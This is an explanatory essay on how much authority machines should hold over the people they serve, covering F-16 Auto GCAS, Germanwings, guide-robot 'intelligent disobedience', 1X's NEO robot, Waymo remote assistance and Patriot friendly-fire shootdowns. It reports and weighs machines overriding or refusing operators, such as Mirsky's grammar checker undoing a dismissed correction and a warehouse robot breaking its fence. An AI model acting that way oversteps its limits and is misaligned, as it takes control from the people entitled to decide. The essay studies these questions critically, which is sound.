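Auto GCAS is meant to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which usually happens because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The US Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people (Fabara, 2012). Engineers had tried warnings, but neither these nor extra training prevented the crashes. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often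 comes when there is no real danger, and pilots learn to ignore it. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning.

Auto GCAS instead repeats three steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard, at five times the force of gravity, starting now.
2. It searches a digital map for the highest ground ahead, looking further into the turn if the aircraft is turning.
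3. If the predicted path touches that ground, it flies the pull-up and then gives control back to the pilot.

The first step predicts the path of the escape maneuver, not the current flight path, so a steep dive toward a mountain doesn't trigger the system while there is still room to pull up.

Engineers used test pilots to decide how late the automatic pull-up should begin. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and rated how anxious they had been. From these tests, the engineers identified a short interval between the moment when pilots would no longer find an automatic pull-up annoying and the last moment when one would still work. A pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is will nearly always have pulled up before this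 interval begins, so a pilot who hasn't probably needs help. Auto GCAS relies only on the assumption that the pilot doesn't want to hit the ground, whereas the assistive arm had to infer its user's goal from a push on a joystick.

### Why saving the aircraft comes third

The designers ranked their three requirements, and a higher one always overrides a lower one:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
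2. Do not interfere: it must not stop pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

If the system can't verify its data, it switches itself off, even though this leaves the pilot unprotected. MCAS originally had no comparable check on its single sensor, but the redesign added such a check.

Ranking the pilot's safety third, below the mission, can save more lives. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which explains an effort to build open-source versions, points out that pilots will turn off a system that keeps interrupting them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a cautious version could prevent 98 of every 100 crashes, but pilots find it so annoying that they fly with it off half the time. It would prevent about 49. A version that acts later could prevent only 90, but if pilots left it on nine times out of ten, it would prevent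 81.

Pilots can also cancel a pull-up while it is happening. As a pull-up approaches, two chevrons on the pilot's display move together. The system acts without the pilot's permission, but a conscious pilot can see the pull-up coming and stop it. In delegation terms, the pilot is on the loop, though perhaps for only a second or two.

F-16s began using Auto GCAS in 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept when the pilot had passed out but less certain when the pilot was conscious and might still have pulled up. Popular Science reported that two pilots passed out over Nevada within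 about six months of each other, one of whom the system rescued at about 2,600 feet.

The fleet's accident record is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on judging individual cases. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16's system had been in service for more than eight years without a crash of this kind. At the 1992–2004 rate, there would have been about 20 in that time, although the Air Force now has fewer F-16s and flies them differently. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

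Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more recklessly, or use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can get. They interviewed only 15 test pilots, and their study doesn't show whether this happens in ordinary squadrons. If it does, the system may be saving some pilots from risks they wouldn't have taken without it.

### Who should have the last word?

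People who want pilots to keep final authority can point to Lion Air. Designers can't foresee every fault, but a pilot can compare the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit, look out of the window, and notice that a reading makes no sense. We also hold captains answerable for their passengers, which is hard to justify if a machine can overrule them and they can't stop it. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, discusses putting a form of Auto GCAS on airliners and describes pilots as "adamant" about keeping final authority.

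The case for machine authority is that in some emergencies the pilot can't make a decision. The pilots who passed out over Nevada couldn't, and even a conscious pilot may have too little time. Preventing a ground collision suits a machine unusually well because there is only one danger, the terrain is accurately mapped, and there is a standard escape manoeuvre that pilots already practise.

Auto GCAS mostly satisfies both sides, because it acts without waiting for the pilot and lets the pilot cancel. They still disagree about whether a pilot who is awake but mistaken should be able to cancel. A disoriented pilot can feel sure that a diving aircraft is level, and may cancel the pull-up that would have saved him. But if he can't cancel, an error by the system can kill him.

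Whether the pilot or the machine should prevail when they disagree depends on which is usually wrong in those cases, not on how often each makes mistakes overall. Suppose that in a million flights the two disagree six times near the ground, five times because the pilot is disoriented and once because of a faulty sensor. Other things being equal, the machine should then prevail, whereas the pilot should if faulty sensors caused five of the six disagreements.

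A machine can have more authority to make a movement that is usually harmless when mistaken, but it should have very little authority to make one that is often dangerous when mistaken. An F-16 that pulls up needlessly usually loses a few seconds and frightens its pilot, while a needless push towards the ground shortly after takeoff can kill everyone on board.

### When the pilot is the danger

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door, and set the autopilot to descend. He changed the selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet in one second, according to Code7700, a site on flying that cites the official report. The French investigation report, BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, concludes that he acted deliberately. He ignored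 air traffic controllers and the people knocking on the door. All 144 passengers and 6 crew died when the plane crashed into the Alps.

The autopilot worked correctly. It followed the commands of the person with authority over it, and nobody else could override him. Anyone who argues from the 737 MAX that a human must always have final authority must also take these 150 deaths into account.

This doesn't mean that airliners should have a system like Auto GCAS. The F-16's version lets the pilot cancel it, and a co-pilot who had practised the autopilot settings on the previous flight would probably have learned how to do that. Only a system he couldn't cancel would have stopped him, but a crew facing a false alarm couldn't cancel it either. Airliners also climb less steeply than fighters, so the software would have to choose between climbing straight ahead and climbing in a turn, which creates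 more chances for error.

The cockpit door presented the same choice about who should have control. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required doors that hijackers couldn't force open, which gave whoever was inside final control over who could enter. Euronews (2016) reported that the French investigators did not recommend changing this, because they thought no system could stop threats from both sides of the door. Most of their recommendations were about people. The co-pilot probably feared losing his licence and his income if he reported his illness. His doctors had no clear rule on when public safety outweighs a patient's confidentiality, and none of them told the authorities.

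A possible compromise is to let pilots switch the system off only if both agree. A pilot alone in the cockpit then couldn't fly into a mountain on purpose, but two pilots could still act on a faulty sensor. A pilot is usually alone only during the cruise, when the plane is high and a needless climb leaves time to sort out the problem. If one pilot collapsed and the system then failed, the other couldn't switch it off. This should be rare, but engineers would need to estimate how rare before anyone could say whether the compromise saves lives.

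### Robots that refuse a command

The Germanwings plane would have needed to reject a command from the pilot in charge. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that robots should sometimes do this, and takes the guide dog as a model. If a blind handler tells the dog to go forward when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is, which trainers call intelligent disobedience.

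Mirsky uses a five-step model that she developed with Peter Stone. Applied to a guide robot whose handler says "forward" at a kerb, it works like this:

1. The robot has a standing goal, to keep the handler safe.
2. It interprets the command, which is to go forward.
3. It infers the handler's plan, which is to cross here, now, to reach the pharmacy.
4. It checks the plan against both goals and finds that a car makes crossing now unsafe.
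5. It responds by waiting, asking, suggesting another crossing or, if necessary, refusing.

The third step goes beyond earlier work on robots that reject commands, which was mainly about whether a robot should carry out the command just given. In Mirsky's example, a handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing she can't use safely, so the robot immediately proposes another route.

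That would be helpful, but the further ahead the robot looks, the more it relies on guesswork. The handler may also know something the robot doesn't, such as that a friend is meeting her at the crossing. A robot that sees a car coming has good reason to stay put, but if it only predicts a problem three streets away, it should tell her and then take the turn if she still wants it.

Refusing to act is also different from acting against a command. When a guide dog stays at the kerb, its handler can still let go of the harness and walk. Mirsky ranks pulling the handler round an obstacle as a higher level of disobedience, because the dog briefly takes control of where they both go. A wheelchair that blends its user's commands with its own falls between refusing and acting against a command. MCAS acted against its pilots' commands, and they couldn't step away as the handler can.

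Some of Mirsky's other examples are harder to defend. One is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. Nobody is in immediate danger, the user has already considered the point, and the software may have wrongly flagged an unusual legal phrase. Another is a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. Mirsky says such high-level disobedience is uncommon in current systems, and also recommends clearly defined limits on what a robot may do by itself. That recommendation conflicts with the warehouse example unless the designers have decided beforehand that the limit doesn't apply in a fire, in which case the robot is acting within its limits.

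As a final safeguard, Mirsky wants human designers to keep ultimate control over the robot's behaviour. The 737 MAX shows that this isn't enough. Boeing's engineers had complete control over what MCAS would do, down to the second, but the pilots had to deal with it without knowing it was there.

### What could justify a refusal?

Prior consent is the simplest justification for an override. A guide dog's handler has trained with the dog, knows it will sometimes disobey, and wants it to. When the dog stops, it overrules what she wants at that moment but does what she asked for in advance. F-16 pilots who leave Auto GCAS on are in a similar position, although a junior officer may not feel free to turn it off. Consent also has limits, since someone who agrees to let a robot stop her from walking into traffic hasn't agreed to let it stop her from buying cigarettes.

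Danger to others can justify a machine in refusing a command without the user's consent. The passengers on the Germanwings flight had a claim to protection whatever the co-pilot wanted. The case for refusing is weaker when only the user is at risk, because competent adults are entitled to take some risks with their own lives. A robot needs its owner's earlier agreement to refuse to take him up a steep path because he might fall, but it doesn't need his agreement to refuse to run over a child.

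A robot can be justified in refusing a command even if most of its refusals are mistakes. Suppose that one command in 200 would take the handler in front of a car, and that the robot refuses 99 per cent of those commands and 1 per cent of the safe ones. In 20,000 commands, it would correctly refuse 99 dangerous ones and wrongly refuse 199 safe ones. About two refusals in three would be wrong, but at the kerb each wrong one would delay the handler by only a few seconds. The same robot would be dangerous if it stopped halfway across the road, where standing still is unsafe. Designers therefore need to know the consequences of a mistaken refusal in each place, as well as how often one happens.

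Disclosure is nearly always necessary. A robot may have no time to explain a refusal as a car approaches, but its maker can tell the user beforehand what it will refuse to do and how to respond. A good safeguard should work even if users know about it. Secrecy would be easier to defend if it stopped dangerous people from getting around the safeguard, but that wasn't why pilots didn't know about MCAS. Disclosure isn't enough by itself, though, because it doesn't fix a bad system.

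The hardest condition is that the user should be able to reverse the refusal. This protects her against the robot's mistakes, but it also lets a malicious user carry on. For most robots, protecting against mistakes should take priority. Suppose an assistive arm refuses to carry hot tea over what its camera identifies as a sleeping baby. If the baby is actually a doll, the user should be able to say so and get her tea. Someone who would lie about that could probably hurt a baby without the arm, so removing the override would prevent little harm. But the co-pilot could kill 150 people only because he was flying the plane. When a machine gives one person that much power, there is a good case for requiring a second person's agreement before anyone can cancel its refusal.

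## A household robot that learns and can be operated from a distance

NEO is a two-legged household robot, about 5 feet 6 inches tall and 66 pounds, made by the Norwegian-American company 1X. It can act on a learned policy, but a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset can also steer it from the company's offices in California. Visitors to a home with a NEO could therefore mistake a person's actions for a machine's, the opposite of what happened to the pilots of the 737 MAX, who didn't know that software was moving their plane's stabiliser.

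### What NEO does by itself

1X began taking orders for its household robot, NEO, on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. According to The Robot Report, the company said that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. If the robot doesn't know how to do a chore, such as folding laundry, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides it through the job. The session gets the chore done and gives the robot an example to learn from.

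The Wall Street Journal tested NEO for a day that October and didn't see it complete a single task on its own, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. A person in a headset controlled everything it did. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously in 2026, though not very well at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't do tasks that take longer than about 30 seconds.

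1X has since introduced a "world model", a learned model of how a scene will change, and claims that it lets NEO generate and carry out actions in countless situations. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (July 2026) still thought that the robot needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

Customers ordered 10,000 robots in five days, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). Full production began in April 2026, but the first robots went to 1X's own staff for testing at home. The company promised that some customers would get theirs in 2026 and others later. In July, Mielnik still expected the first deliveries to American homes at the end of the year, with operators steering the robots at first (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026). So the evidence about NEO comes mostly from demonstrations, press tests and the company's promises,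 with hardly any from customers' homes.

### Four parties, one body

In a home with a NEO, four parties can direct the same pair of hands.

| Party | What it decides | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Which chores to do, when to book an operator, which rooms are off limits | What the robot and the operator can manage |
| Remote operator | Each movement during a session | The owner's booking and 1X's rules |
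| 1X | How to train the policy, what operators may do, what each update changes | The law, its contract with the owner, its reputation |
| Learned policy | The movements when nobody is steering | Whatever limits 1X has built in |

Suppose an owner tells NEO to clear the table, and has booked an operator for three o'clock because the robot is clumsy with wine glasses. The robot starts carrying plates under its learned policy, and the operator takes over at three. At some point the robot drops a glass, which cuts a visiting child's foot. If the policy was controlling the robot, an investigator would ask how 1X had tested it with glasses. If the operator was controlling it, the investigator would ask about his training, the delay in the connection, and how well he could see the child. In either case, she might ask why the owner left a child alone with the robot.

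Nobody in the room may be able to tell her who was controlling the robot. Even when a robot's movement is legible enough to show where its hand is going, it doesn't show who is moving it. The robot would have to record who was in control at each moment. The record would need only times and names, so 1X could keep it without storing video of anyone's kitchen.

Switching control between the operator and the robot is also a risk in itself. In December 2025, a Tesla robot fell over on camera after its operator apparently disconnected, SlashGear reports. If a two-legged robot loses its operator while holding a pan of soup, its software has to keep it upright and put the pan down, so an owner who books a human operator still relies on that software.

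1X says that operators take over only when the owner asks, but the company can change the software that enforces this rule. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a Reddit user who worries that police with a warrant could have an operator search a house through the robot while its owner is out shopping. That is speculation, and a court might well refuse. But the worry has a real basis, because someone who gains control of NEO can open closed drawers, which they couldn't do through a security camera.

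### Who has agreed to what

Anyone who places an order under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) agrees to the terms and declares that they have read and consent to the privacy policy. Early buyers consented about a year before the robot was due, when hardly anyone outside the company had seen it work. They were agreeing to more than a purchase, because the first wave of robots is meant to learn from a range of real homes. Abdullahi writes in *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* that these customers will in effect help train later versions.

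1X says it doesn't sell this data or use it to build a profile of the owner, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. Opting out of training doesn't make a session private, though, because an operator has to see the kitchen to clean it. An owner can refuse sessions altogether, but if NEO can do little alone beyond tasks like opening doors, she loses most of the use of an expensive machine. Refusing will become easier as the robot improves, but it may never be easy for a disabled owner who depends on it for meals.

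Defenders of these robots point out that people already give up some privacy whenever a housekeeper or an electrician comes in. This is a fair argument for owners who knowingly let a stranger in, but a weaker one for their guests. A guest who sees a housekeeper can lower her voice or go into another room. To do the same around NEO, she has to know that a person can operate it and that someone is doing so now. 1X lets owners blur faces in the video and mark areas where the robot may not go. Blurring helps, but an operator who hears a guest's name and the story of her divorce can still identify her and learn about her private life.

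Even if the dishes get clean, it matters whether a household robot is acting on its own or a person is operating it from a distance. Someone might walk out of the shower in a towel because she thinks only a machine is in the hall. A hidden operator watching through the robot takes away her choice about who sees her.

Children can't give this consent, so their parents give it for them. A parent who agrees to let an operator fold the laundry hasn't necessarily agreed to let a stranger hear whatever a six-year-old tells the robot. A child who talks to NEO every day can't be expected to understand that somebody else is sometimes listening. Parents could book sessions during school hours, and the robot could announce aloud when an operator takes over and leaves. The announcement would help guests and children more than a contract clause they never saw. 1X also needs to tell its operators what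 to do if a child says that someone is hurting her.

### The people wearing the headsets

Disclosure also matters to operators. An owner who believes he is alone with a machine may swear at it or undress in front of it, and the operator has to see and hear this. Ynet News' *NEO* raises questions about operators' pay and conditions, and points out that their work trains machines that may eventually replace them. Training a successor isn't wrong in itself, and people do it in many jobs. But when an operator cleans a kitchen, 1X also gets a recording it can use for years, so a fair wage should reflect both the cleaning and the recording. Operators should also be free to end a session without losing pay if an owner abuses them.

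1X has a strong reason to reduce the number of operators it needs. If each of 10,000 owners booked one hour a week, it would need 250 people steering robots for 40 hours a week, and more if many owners wanted the same hours. It could reduce that number by training the policy well or by letting the policy take over chores before it was ready, and no one could tell from the budget which it had done.

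### Advising a car and driving it

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses far fewer people per machine because its remote assistants don't drive the cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question, such as whether a road is closed, to a shared pool of assistants, and whoever is available answers or suggests a path. The car keeps control of steering and braking, and can reject the advice. Waymo described this system in a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, whose office published it with other companies' replies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

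The difference matters partly because of delay. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay between car and assistant as 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A round trip from abroad takes half a second, in which a car at 25 miles per hour travels about 5.6 metres. That delay would be dangerous if someone were steering from a distance, but it hardly matters when an assistant is advising a car that has already stopped. Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says it has used the tool only in training.

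Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The number of cars on the road per assistant will be lower, since some are parked or charging. Roughly half of the assistants are in the Philippines. In its letter, Waymo declined to state its ratio of operators to vehicles, calling it confidential, although its published figures give an approximate ratio. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help, which would show more about the cars' autonomy than the number of staff does.

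Advice can determine what a car does even if the car remains formally in control. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote assistant, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, but the Waymo had been the first to stop and would presumably have waited longer without the advice.

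Waymo's main safeguard is that the car refuses unsafe suggestions. This can work if an assistant proposes a path and the car sees a cyclist in it, but it is much weaker if the assistant is wrong about the fact the car was unsure of. Markey asks in his report whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether the connection was slow. Neither seems a likely explanation, since the assistant was in Michigan and the stop arms were still out when the car passed. A simpler safeguard would be for the car not to rely on a "No" alone about a possible school bus while its own cameras still suggest one.

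Working conditions may affect the assistants' answers. Waymo measures assistants on correctness and handling time, and after a mistake it immediately suspends an assistant's certification until they have retrained. It also keeps interactions short and lets tired assistants log out. The NTSB's account does not link the wrong answer to time pressure, but a company that times its assistants should check whether faster answers are more often wrong.

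### When hundreds of cars asked at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests arrived faster than assistants could answer them, and some cars waited in the road.

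Just over 800 Waymos entered the affected area and made 1,593 stops that Waymo had to report, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. City staff called the company's emergency line 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Somebody had to go and retrieve a car more than 60 times.

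One assistant for every 43 cars can be more than enough on an ordinary day but far too few in a blackout. The companies won't say how often cars request help, so the following numbers are invented. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars has about 70 assistants. If each car requests help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, 25 assistants can handle all the requests. If 800 of those cars start requesting help every two minutes during a blackout, the fleet needs about 218 assistants. With only 70, the queue grows until the blackout ends.

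The cars also got in one another's way. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, points out that assistants may need to free some cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate problem. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He seems right about the cause, but the software helped to create the demand for human help, because cars waited at junctions for confirmation from people who had no time to give it.

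Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for emergencies, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative couldn't tell the city how many people the company had added. Since 1 July 2026, California has required driverless-car companies to let emergency workers reach a human within 30 seconds. Waymo also updated its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update should leave fewer cars stranded, but it also moves some decisions from people to software.

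Household robots could face a similar surge in demand for operators. If a faulty update left thousands of NEOs unable to load a dishwasher, their owners would be annoyed, but if it left them unable to help people out of bed, the shortage of operators would be an emergency. 1X couldn't solve it with advice alone, because each robot would need a person to steer it.

### What a good record can't prove

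Companies hope that robots will need less human help as they learn. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) examines how much a manufacturer can know about a robot that has learned its behaviour. A buyer would like the manual to guarantee what the robot will do under normal conditions, but Marino and Tamburrini argue that the manufacturer may be unable to give that guarantee.

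They begin with one of the more demanding standards in the theory of machine learning, "probably approximately correct" learning. For some problems, mathematicians can prove that a program given enough examples will probably learn a rule that is nearly right:

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the error rate people are willing to accept, and δ is the chance that the training examples were misleading enough to produce a worse rule. With ε at 0.001 and δ at 0.05, a robot that puts things away has at least a 95 per cent chance of learning a rule that misplaces, on average, no more than one object in 1,000. If it handles 200 objects a day, that allows an average of one mistake every five days.

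The formula counts errors without regard to how serious they are, so putting a bottle of drain cleaner in the toy box counts the same as putting a sock in the wrong drawer. Marino and Tamburrini stress that the rare errors such a proof permits may be disastrous. The proof also assumes that the robot's examples come from a fixed distribution and are all labelled correctly. Some fairly simple kinds of rule can't be learned to this standard at all.

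Engineers usually train a robot on one set of examples and test it on another. Unless both sets represent the situations the robot will meet later, a good test result doesn't show that it will do well in them. Marino and Tamburrini compare the difficulty of justifying the assumption that the sets are representative to the philosophical problem of induction, which is how to show that the future will resemble the past.

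Suppose a robot breaks one in 1,000 ordinary glasses but one in five glasses with thin stems. In the homes of the company's staff, where 2 per cent of glasses have thin stems, it breaks about 0.5 per cent of the glasses it handles. In a customer's home where half the glasses have thin stems, it breaks about 10 per cent. Even honest tests in the staff's homes would therefore underestimate how often it breaks glasses in the customer's home. Testing in employees' homes, as 1X is doing, is much better than testing only in a laboratory, but employees of a robotics company may also have fewer toddlers, oxygen tanks or frail parents at home than its customers.

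People also hire a new housekeeper on her past record, and she hasn't seen their glasses either, but she can notice that they look fragile and ask whether to wash them by hand. Engineers can train a robot to stop when an object looks unfamiliar. This would help, but the robot's ability to recognize unfamiliar objects is also learned and can fail in the same way.

### Paying for what nobody predicted

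Matthias argued that such limits leave a responsibility gap, because nobody controls what a learning machine does. Marino and Tamburrini reply that he applies the requirement of control too widely. In their view, moral responsibility requires control, but the law has long assigned responsibility without it. Parents may have to pay for damage their children do, and owners for damage their pets do, even when no clear causal chain leads back to them. Producers may have to pay because they expect to profit, on the old principle that whoever benefits from an activity should bear its burdens.

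They would therefore begin by asking which kinds of damage are possible, which ones society can tolerate, and how to share the cost of compensation, rather than who caused the harm. Society has to answer these questions. Engineers should supply evidence about the risks but shouldn't decide alone, since the answers also depend on who benefits from the robots and who has access to them.

The strongest objection is that this changes the subject, because Matthias asked who deserves blame, not who should pay. Marino and Tamburrini themselves concede that any gap would concern moral responsibility. Their conclusion that there are "no responsibility gaps" is therefore true only if responsibility includes liability.

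The objection defeats that conclusion but not their proposal, since the child with the cut foot needs treatment whoever is to blame. Makers may also bear more blame than Matthias allowed. A maker who can't predict which mistake a robot will make can still limit the harm it does, and may be to blame for not trying. For example, NEO's artificial tendons limit the force it can exert by accident. But NEO can also lift up to 154 pounds, so 1X has to decide whether it may lift anything heavy near a child.

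### When an update changes what the owner delegated

Owners decide what to delegate to a robot based on what it can do at the time. Suppose a father lets NEO tidy his daughter's room because it can pick up toys but can't open cupboards. An update then teaches it to open them. The next week, it puts the toys in the cupboard where he keeps his medicines and leaves the door open. He gave the same order as before, but because of the update, that order now delegates more than he intended.

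1X promises that NEO will gain abilities with each update, and many owners will welcome this. The company could install safety fixes automatically but leave new abilities off until the owner turns them on, one room at a time if she likes. Asking her about every small improvement would be a nuisance, so the company should ask only when an update lets the robot reach, carry or open something it couldn't before.

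Repairs need checking too. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated its cars on 17 November 2025 and believed they then handled school buses better than human drivers. The assistant's wrong answer in Austin came eight weeks later. The update may still have improved the software, but the car could also make the same mistake when the people advising it were wrong.

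### European rules for products that change after sale

Two new European laws deal with household robots of this kind. One is the Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product. A court deciding whether a robot was defective must consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning after sale.

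Under the old rules, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product left its hands. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A court must also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the injured person shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. In countries that keep the defence, a manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But that time now extends through the period when the manufacturer still controls the product, so a company that sends updates for years can't rely only on what was known when it sold the product. According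 to the directive's preamble, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

This comes close to what Marino and Tamburrini wanted. If the policy dropped the glass, the directive would help the child with the cut foot. If the operator dropped it, her parents might have to rely on ordinary negligence law, since an employee's carelessness isn't obviously a defect in the robot. The guest in the towel would have to rely on data protection law, because the directive doesn't treat a loss of privacy as damage by itself.

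The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is meant to prevent harm. Before selling a machine whose behaviour will evolve, the maker must assess the foreseeable hazards of the intended changes. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The machine must also be able to record each version of safety software installed after sale and keep that record for five years after the upload.

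The regulation excludes many electrical household appliances that other European safety rules cover, so it may not apply to a home humanoid. If it did, the limit on tasks would be hard to apply. An industrial arm that welds car doors has a defined task, but if NEO's defined task is "housework", that includes almost anything it could do in a house. Someone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, but the regulation counts a change as substantial only if the manufacturer hadn't foreseen or planned it. An update that teaches NEO to open cupboards would not count, because the manufacturer planned it, even if a father using the robot hadn't expected the change.

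## Autonomous weapons and the limits of delegation

Weapons that choose their own targets raise the question of whether people should delegate some actions at all, however well a machine performs them. Operators can often veto an attack, but this power can do little to prevent mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three men aboard.

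### Two aircraft that the software took for missiles

A Patriot battery's radar tracks nearby flying objects, and its software classifies each one by features such as speed, height and direction. In semi-automatic mode, the crew has to approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself unless the crew stops it. The automatic mode exists because a ballistic missile can leave a crew very little time to respond.

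Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. Believing they were defending themselves, the battery's crew fired and killed the Tornado's pilot, Kevin Main, and navigator, David Williams.

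The British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, concluded that several things had gone wrong together. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed without warning its crew. The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad for a war against Iraq because they covered the many types in use around the world. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had no data link to headquarters and saw only what their own radar showed. Their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

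On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system was in automatic mode, and only the launchers' standby setting kept it from firing. When an order came to make the launchers ready, the system fired without a separate order to fire.

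In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review. The Patriots had done well against the nine Iraqi missiles they engaged, but the board criticised the unreliable identification query, the poor links between batteries and the rest of the force, and a largely automatic way of operating that crews had learned to trust. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

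### A veto with nothing to base it on

Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the period that the board reviewed, or more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile. At that ratio, even very accurate software produces many false alarms relative to real ones. Software that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would classify 99.99 per cent of sorties correctly, but it would still raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong.

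A crew could catch those errors only by using information that the software lacked. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, but the radar track and the failed query both supported firing, and the crew had no other source to consult. Its approval therefore added no independent check. That crew was in the loop, while the crew that shot down the F/A-18 was at most on the loop, yet both aircraft were lost. A data link showing the positions of friendly aircraft would have helped the Tornado more than an additional confirmation step.

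Waiting would also have helped, but the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them. If nobody had been inside the battery, its commander could have risked losing a radar to be surer of the target. Supporters of autonomous weapons emphasize this advantage.

### Arkin's case for the machine

On the usual definition, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that its user may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. Such a weapon need not use AI. For example, a Patriot missile system in automatic mode fits the definition, although its software follows rules that engineers wrote. In *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) call selecting and engaging targets the "critical functions".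 They worry much less about a drone that only steers itself to a place, because the laws of war, criminal responsibility and the moral choice to harm someone all concern selecting and attacking a target.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot needn't shoot first to protect itself. It doesn't panic or take revenge for a dead friend, and it may have better sensors. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. He designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks every proposed attack and allows it only if it breaks no coded prohibition and the robot's orders require it.

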